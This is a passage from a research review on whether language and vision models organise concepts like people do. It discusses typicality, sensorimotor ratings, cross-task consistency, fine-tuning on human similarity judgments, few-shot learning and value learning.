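where I(X; C) measures how far knowing an item's category narrows down which item it is, and the spread is the average squared distance from the items' vectors to the centre of their category. A lower score is more efficient, and the groups from k-means always scored lower than human categories. But k-means looks for groups with a small spread in the model's own vectors, so human categories were at a disadvantage from the start. This comparison is weak evidence that people and models organise concepts by different principles.

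A model may also encode more about typicality than these cosines suggest. In *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*, Gupta, Haarer and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to rate, in five languages, how typical items were of eight categories. They compared its ratings with lists people had made when naming members of each category. The average rank correlation was 0.74 in French, 0.69 in English, 0.46 in German and 0.44 in Spanish. It was only 0.17 in Portuguese, but the Portuguese lists came from children.

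The prompt explained typicality with the example of a robin and a penguin, and the two studies differ in their models, items and human data. Even so, the higher correlations suggest that weak typicality in a model's vectors need not mean weak typicality in its answers. These correlations are averages, and agreement varied widely between categories. GPT-4o-mini agreed well with people about animals but generally poorly about professions, vegetables and vehicles. Gupta and colleagues collected no similarity judgments, so we can't tell from their study whether agreement on similarity would have predicted which categories had poor agreement on typicality.

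### Senses and movement

Xu and colleagues found the weakness in language models' sensory and motor features by having GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rate words on 18 scales, using the same instructions that people received. Seven scales, such as how exciting or how large something is, were not directly about the senses or movement. Six measured how much people experience something through a particular sense, and five measured how much they experience it through actions with a particular part of the body. For each model and scale, Xu and colleagues tested whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another.

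They found no sign of a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on the first seven scales, but in only 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. All six of these sensory and movement results came from GPT-4. GPT-4 learned from images as well as text, and it improved most over GPT-3.5 on scales related to vision. We would expect this if images helped, but the two models differ in many other ways.

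The similarity structures that Xu and colleagues built from the ratings also matched people's less well on the sensory and movement scales than on the others. The structures and the features came from the same ratings, so this is not independent evidence. No one tested sorting or inference, so we don't know whether the weaker agreement would affect how the models use the words. For example, a model that misjudges how much people use their hands with a hammer could still correctly infer from text that a mallet will drive in a tent peg.

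### The same concepts in different tasks

If a model has a stable concept of a snake, how it relates snakes to other animals shouldn't depend much on how it is asked. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* tested this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians, using feature lists, triplets and direct similarity ratings of all 435 pairs. For the feature lists, GPT-3 first described each item and then answered yes or no to whether it had each of 580 features, such as whether alligators are ectothermic (cold-blooded).

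The human data came from Dutch-speaking students for the feature lists and from Americans for the other two tasks. Even so, the three human structures were similar, with distances in one explaining 72% to 96% of the variance in another. GPT-3's agreement with them depended heavily on the task:

| GPT-3's task | Variance explained in human feature lists | In human triplets | In human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
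| Feature lists | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Triplets | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

Testing GPT-3 only with feature lists would suggest that its concepts are very human-like, while testing it only with ratings would suggest the opposite. The study suggests that people's answers draw on a common core of knowledge, whereas a language model computes a word's meaning afresh from its context.

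The evidence for this is less clear than it seems. The similarity structures from GPT-3's feature lists and triplets shared 72% of their variance, as much as the least similar pair of human structures, but its ratings agreed poorly with both. GPT-3 may simply have been bad at using a rating scale, as small models are bad at answering triplets. Much of the agreement among the human structures probably comes from the difference between tools and reptiles, because people's triplets and ratings showed little structure within either group.

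GPT-3 is long out of date, and some of the other models tested became more consistent when they reasoned step by step. The study came closest to testing inference with its yes-or-no questions about features, but it used the answers only to calculate similarities. The individual answers could have revealed more. If a model's similarity judgments and inferences depend on the same concepts, it should tend to make unusual inferences about the items it places unusually close together or far apart.

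## Training a model to match human similarity

If a model's concepts depend on its similarity structure, making that structure more human-like should help the model generalise as people do. Researchers can test this by training a model on human similarity judgments and seeing what else changes.

### From human choices to a new model

The obvious method is to fine-tune a vision model, which means continuing its training, on the THINGS choices. But those 4.7 million choices concern only 1,854 pictures. As Lampinen and Greff (2025) explain in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, a powerful model quickly overfits such a small set and forgets many of its earlier skills. They belong to the team behind a method that avoids this, which Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) describe in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*:

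1. Take a strong model, a large version of SigLIP, and leave its weights unchanged. Fit a linear probe to the THINGS choices, with a penalty that keeps each picture's neighbours roughly the same. The model and probe together are the teacher.
2. Run 1.28 million ImageNet photographs through the teacher, and sort their vectors into 500 clusters.
3. Draw 10 million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and record how likely the teacher is to pick each photograph as the odd one out.
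4. Fine-tune another model, the student, until its probabilities are close to the teacher's.

The probe raised the teacher's accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%, about 85% of the way from chance to the noise ceiling. For each triplet, the student's error is

Σ p log(p/q)

where p is the teacher's probability for each of the three photographs and q is the student's. If the teacher's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student's are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the error is 0.18. It falls to zero only when all three match, so the student also learns how close a choice is. A second penalty keeps the student's weights near their original values.

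In 2023, some of the same researchers compared two ways of transforming a model's vectors. The one that explicitly preserved each picture's original nearest neighbours matched human similarity judgments slightly less well, but did better on other tasks.

### What the human judgments add

The teacher is also a better vision model than most of its students, so a student might improve just by copying it. The preprint of the same title, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), includes a control for this, in which the teacher had no probe and the students therefore learned nothing from human choices. These are the average accuracies of seven students:

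| Test | Before fine-tuning | Teacher without human data | Teacher with human data | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS | 41.5% | 48.2% | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| Levels, three different categories | 44.5% | 54.7% | 67.5% | 61.9% |
| Levels, all from one category | 51.6% | 57.6% | 60.7% | 65.9% |
| Levels, two from one category | 86.7% | 91.4% | 93.8% | 89.2% |

Levels is a new set of odd-one-out choices by 473 people, with five answers per triplet. Models are scored against the majority answer. The human score is how often one person agreed with the majority of the other four. As in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, this score is not a noise ceiling, so a model can exceed it.

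Human data made the most difference to broad distinctions. Before fine-tuning, for example, one image classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, but afterwards it placed them near other animals. Within categories, about two thirds of the average gain came from copying the teacher without any human data, and DINOv1, which started with the best score, did not improve. We would expect human data to help less here, because random THINGS triplets rarely contain three objects from the same category. Fine-tuning improved the match to a separate set of within-category ratings for animals and cars, but made no clear difference for fruits, furniture or vegetables.

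The students also became better at predicting which choices people find hard. For triplets from three different categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times had ranged from −0.01 to 0.18 and rose to about 0.5. Muttenthaler and colleagues also showed people cases where students of the two teachers disagreed. Every participant agreed more often with the student whose teacher had learned from human choices. The other student relied more on superficial features of style.

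### New categories and unusual pictures

To find out whether more human-like similarities help with other tasks, Muttenthaler and colleagues first tested one-shot learning, in which a simple classifier gets a single labelled picture of each category. Four models each learned ten sets of categories, such as birds, flowers or scenes. Fine-tuning improved accuracy in 32 of the 40 cases, and DINOv2's accuracy on breeds of pets rose 2.7-fold. Most of the improvement also appeared when the teacher had no human data, so most of it is not evidence for the value of human similarity. Adding the human data produced a small but statistically significant further gain.

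Another test, BREEDS, checks whether a classifier trained to recognise dogs from some breeds, such as Dalmatians, also recognises dogs from others, such as poodles. All the models improved, including the teacher's own network, which was fine-tuned in the same way but had no stronger model to copy. But BREEDS takes its pictures from ImageNet, so the models had probably seen other pictures of poodles during fine-tuning.

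Fine-tuning had mixed results on unusual pictures. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points on average. The average gains were only 1.8 points on pictures with noise, blur or other damage and 1.4 points on drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions of objects. The SigLIP models got slightly worse on both. For SigLIP 2, a newer model that was stronger to begin with, fine-tuning made little difference on tests of this kind or reduced accuracy.

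Fine-tuning directly on THINGS did more harm, lowering one-shot accuracy on ImageNet below that of the original model in almost every setting tested. So training a model on human similarity judgments can make it worse at learning new categories.

### A score that was the target of training

When an ordinary vision model scores well on THINGS, it has arrived at human-like similarities without being trained on human similarity judgments. One possible explanation is that it shares features with people. But if a model has been trained on those judgments, the training explains the score. The model may have learned whatever properties predict human choices in the training pictures, including backgrounds such as the snow behind wolves.

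Levels is better evidence because different people judged different pictures. It shows that the fine-tuned models' match with human judgments extends beyond the THINGS objects. But Levels is still an odd-one-out task, and its pictures come from ImageNet, like those in the training triplets.

A model can match human similarity judgments about as well as another model and still be much worse at learning new categories. In one of their control experiments, Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a network from scratch on the teacher's triplets alone. It scored almost as well on THINGS as the models that had prior training, and it equaled them on two of the four BREEDS tests. But when it had to learn ImageNet categories from a single example each, its accuracy was about 27%, compared with 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size that matched people's judgments about as well.

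Fine-tuning also leaves each picture with one fixed vector, so it does not replace the context-sensitive similarities tested in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*.

### Why low alignment can go with fast learning

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, predicted that models learn well from a few examples if their similarities agree with people's either very often or very rarely, and worst if they agree about half the time.

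In their argument, Alice can see a new object and Bob cannot. He has to work out where it belongs among n familiar objects in a space with d dimensions. Alice answers questions such as "Is it closer to the cat than to the hammer?" If they agree about all similarities, Bob needs on the order of d log n answers. If they disagree about a share ε of them, each answer is misleading with probability ε and carries only

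C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information. Bob then needs 1/C times as many answers:

| Share of similarities on which they disagree | Information per answer | Answers needed, compared with full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 1 × |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 1.9 × |
| 30% | 0.12 bits | 8.4 × |
| 50% | 0 bits | No number is enough |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 1.9 × |
| 100% | 1 bit | 1 × |

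Bob does well at 90% because he can reverse every answer, provided he knows that most are wrong for him. Category labels can be translated into such answers, so the same reasoning should apply to a model that learns from a few labelled pictures.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested the prediction on 491 vision models, using more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. As predicted, models with very high or very low alignment learned better from few examples than those in the middle. Robustness followed a similar pattern. On ImageNet-A, accuracy averaged 60% for the five most aligned models, 10% for the five closest to average alignment, and 31% for the five least aligned.

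The good results at the low end may have a different cause. The theory puts the worst performance at 50% agreement with people, but the analysis measured how far each model was from the average alignment of the 491 models. A model near the bottom of that ranking may have similarities that are almost unrelated to human ones rather than reversed, and the theory predicts that such a model should learn worst. Some model families also cluster together, such as the BEiT models, which all had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, perhaps because of how their developers trained them. High alignment seems to go with good few-shot learning, but a model can learn well without it.

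### The problem of general capability

Even at the high end, alignment may not be what makes the models learn well. More or better training data could make a model both more human-like and better at many other tasks. For example, Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that training first on a larger version of ImageNet raised both alignment and few-shot accuracy, as did distillation, in which one model is trained to imitate another.

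They tried to remove the effect of general capability by correcting their correlations for each model's accuracy on ImageNet. Distance from the average alignment still accounted for about 20% of the variation in one-shot accuracy on everyday objects, but less for pictures of clothing and least for handwritten digits. For robustness, the corrected correlations were at most 0.24, which corresponds to about 6% of the remaining variation. ImageNet accuracy is only one measure of capability, so the correction may be incomplete.

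The same problem arises for language models. Studdiford and colleagues found that how well a model matches human similarity is more closely related to its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, than to its score on MuSR, another reasoning benchmark. The match overlaps only partly with capability, since no benchmark fully accounted for it.

Fine-tuning avoids much of this difficulty because researchers can compare the same model before and after. They still need a control for everything else the training changes. In the one-shot learning experiments, the teacher without human data served as that control, and it accounted for most of the gain.

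### Are human-aligned features easier to interpret?

A model with human-like similarities might also have internal features that are easier for people to understand. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this with six vision models in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They extracted the features with sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent a vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where it was active, and an artificial image made to activate it. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, while others described the feature in words. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

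On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the classifier ViT-B scored 86 and the smaller ViT-S scored 80. CLIP and DINOv3 also scored about 80, while SigLIP and DINOv2 scored 71. Models that matched people better on THINGS had more interpretable features, with a rank correlation of 0.84 for clicking and 0.85 for two measures of the descriptions. Agreement with people about finer similarities showed no such relationship with interpretability.

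With six models, these correlations are fragile. On the triplets from three different categories in Levels, which also test broad similarities, they were between 0.6 and 0.71 and not statistically significant. The THINGS result also conflicts with Muttenthaler and colleagues' figures. Four of the models, or close relatives of them, appear in both studies:

| Model | Clicking score in the interpretability study | THINGS accuracy before fine-tuning |
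|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 34.9% |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 39.3% |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 43.2% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 51.2% |

Here, models that match people less have more interpretable features. This finding does not refute Colin and colleagues, because the two teams used separately trained versions of ViT-B and ViT-S and may have calculated alignment differently. But it suggests that Colin and colleagues' result depends heavily on such choices.

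They also found that interpretability correlated more strongly with how much a feature's activity was concentrated in one part of the picture. A feature that responds to a wheel is probably easier to locate than one that responds to a whole street scene, however closely the model's similarities match human ones. None of the six models had been fine-tuned on human similarity judgments. A more direct test would be to run the same experiment on one model before and after such training, which is possible because Muttenthaler and colleagues have released their fine-tuned models.

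### Learning human values

If AI systems must share our concepts before they can share our values, human-like representations should make values easier to learn. Wynn and Sucholutsky (2023) tested a version of this prediction in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They used a multi-armed bandit, a task in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options and learns each one's reward only by trying it. The options were written descriptions of actions, and the rewards reflected people's judgments of those actions. The experiments covered morality and then ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness. To measure alignment, Wynn and Sucholutsky collected similarity judgments of the actions from people and from several language models.

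Such an agent has to explore, but some of the actions are harmful. A made-up example shows how similarity could help. Suppose the agent has learned that returning a lost wallet earns a reward of 1 and keeping it earns −1. It now considers selling a phone that it has found, and estimates the reward as an average of the two known rewards, weighted by similarity. If it gives selling the phone a similarity of 0.8 to keeping the wallet and 0.2 to returning it, as a person might, the estimate is

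0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6

and the agent can avoid the action without trying it. If its similarities are 0.4 and 0.6 instead, the estimate is +0.2, and it may sell the phone to find out.

Wynn and Sucholutsky found that agents with more human-like representations explored more safely and generalised better to other actions. This is closer to conceptual alignment than an odd-one-out score, because the agents had to use similarity to predict something else. But people may judge two actions alike partly because they disapprove of both. Similarity judgments would then already contain some of the values the agent is supposed to learn, and the agent could benefit from them without understanding what makes an action wrong. For example, it might correctly avoid breaking a stranger's car window, but also refuse to break one to rescue a child from a hot car.
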